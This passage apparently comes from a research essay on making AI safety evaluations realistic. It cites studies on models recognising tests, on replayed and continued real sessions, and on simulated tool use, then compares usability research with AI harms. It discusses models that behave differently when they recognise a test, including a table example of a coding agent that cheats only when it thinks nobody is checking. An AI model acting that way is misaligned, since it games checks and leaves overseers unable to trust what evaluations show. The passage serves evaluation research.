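Some clues come from the task itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do. A model given a chance to sabotage such work could reasonably suspect a test, however convincing the other people in the conversation were. Mundane tasks do not solve the problem either. *Improving Evaluation Realism* started audits from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still chose the audit over the original less than 20 percent of the time.

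Tests built from real conversations are much harder for a model to recognize as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each conventional test as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. Real material also made simulations more convincing for coding agents, whose tools depend on files and services outside the conversation. A judge model mistook simulated tool use for real tool use in 11.6 percent of comparisons at first, but in 49.5 percent once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

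*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) combines the two approaches by having an auditor continue a real session. Its researchers check whether the continuation seems less realistic than the original session. Continuing the session allows a longer exchange than a single replayed reply, but a model again predicts what the user would do next.

### Sorting the harms

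The usability record bears much more closely on some AI harms than on others:

| Kind of harm | Example | How closely the record bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Users misunderstand or leave something out | A parent forgets to mention a second medicine | Closely |
| Developers do not know the people affected | A chatbot gives unsafe advice about a local custom | Fairly closely |
| Harm builds up over months | Someone becomes dependent on a chatbot | Loosely |
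| An attacker seeks the harm | A criminal gets instructions for a poison | Only on gaps in the threat model |
| A model behaves differently when it recognises a test | A coding agent cheats only when it thinks nobody is checking | Hardly at all |

The comparison holds best for misunderstandings and omissions, which both practices can miss because they represent users inaccurately. The walkthrough analysts were wrong about what teachers knew and wanted, and simulated patients differed from real people in what they told the chatbot and what they did with its answer.

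The nearest parallel for people whom developers do not know is the study of blind people's problems with websites. The official guidelines did not cover about half of those problems. Gaikwad cites a similar result from UbuntuGuard, a safety test built from queries by 155 African experts. It showed that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages.

Usability research helps less with harms that develop over months, because its tests usually lasted an hour or two, long enough to reveal a confusing menu but not a growing dependence on the product. Chat logs are better evidence about these harms than any comparison with usability inspection.

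Harms that attackers seek resemble program bugs more than usability problems, because a red teamer can run the attack and see whether it works. The evidence on usability inspection is relevant only to the choice of attack goals, which can have gaps just as an inspector's checklist can.

When a model recognises tests, bringing in real people, the usual remedy in usability research, may fail too. The conversations that GPT-5.2 wrongly classified as tests mostly came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. It might also classify a laboratory volunteer's questions about an invented illness as a test.
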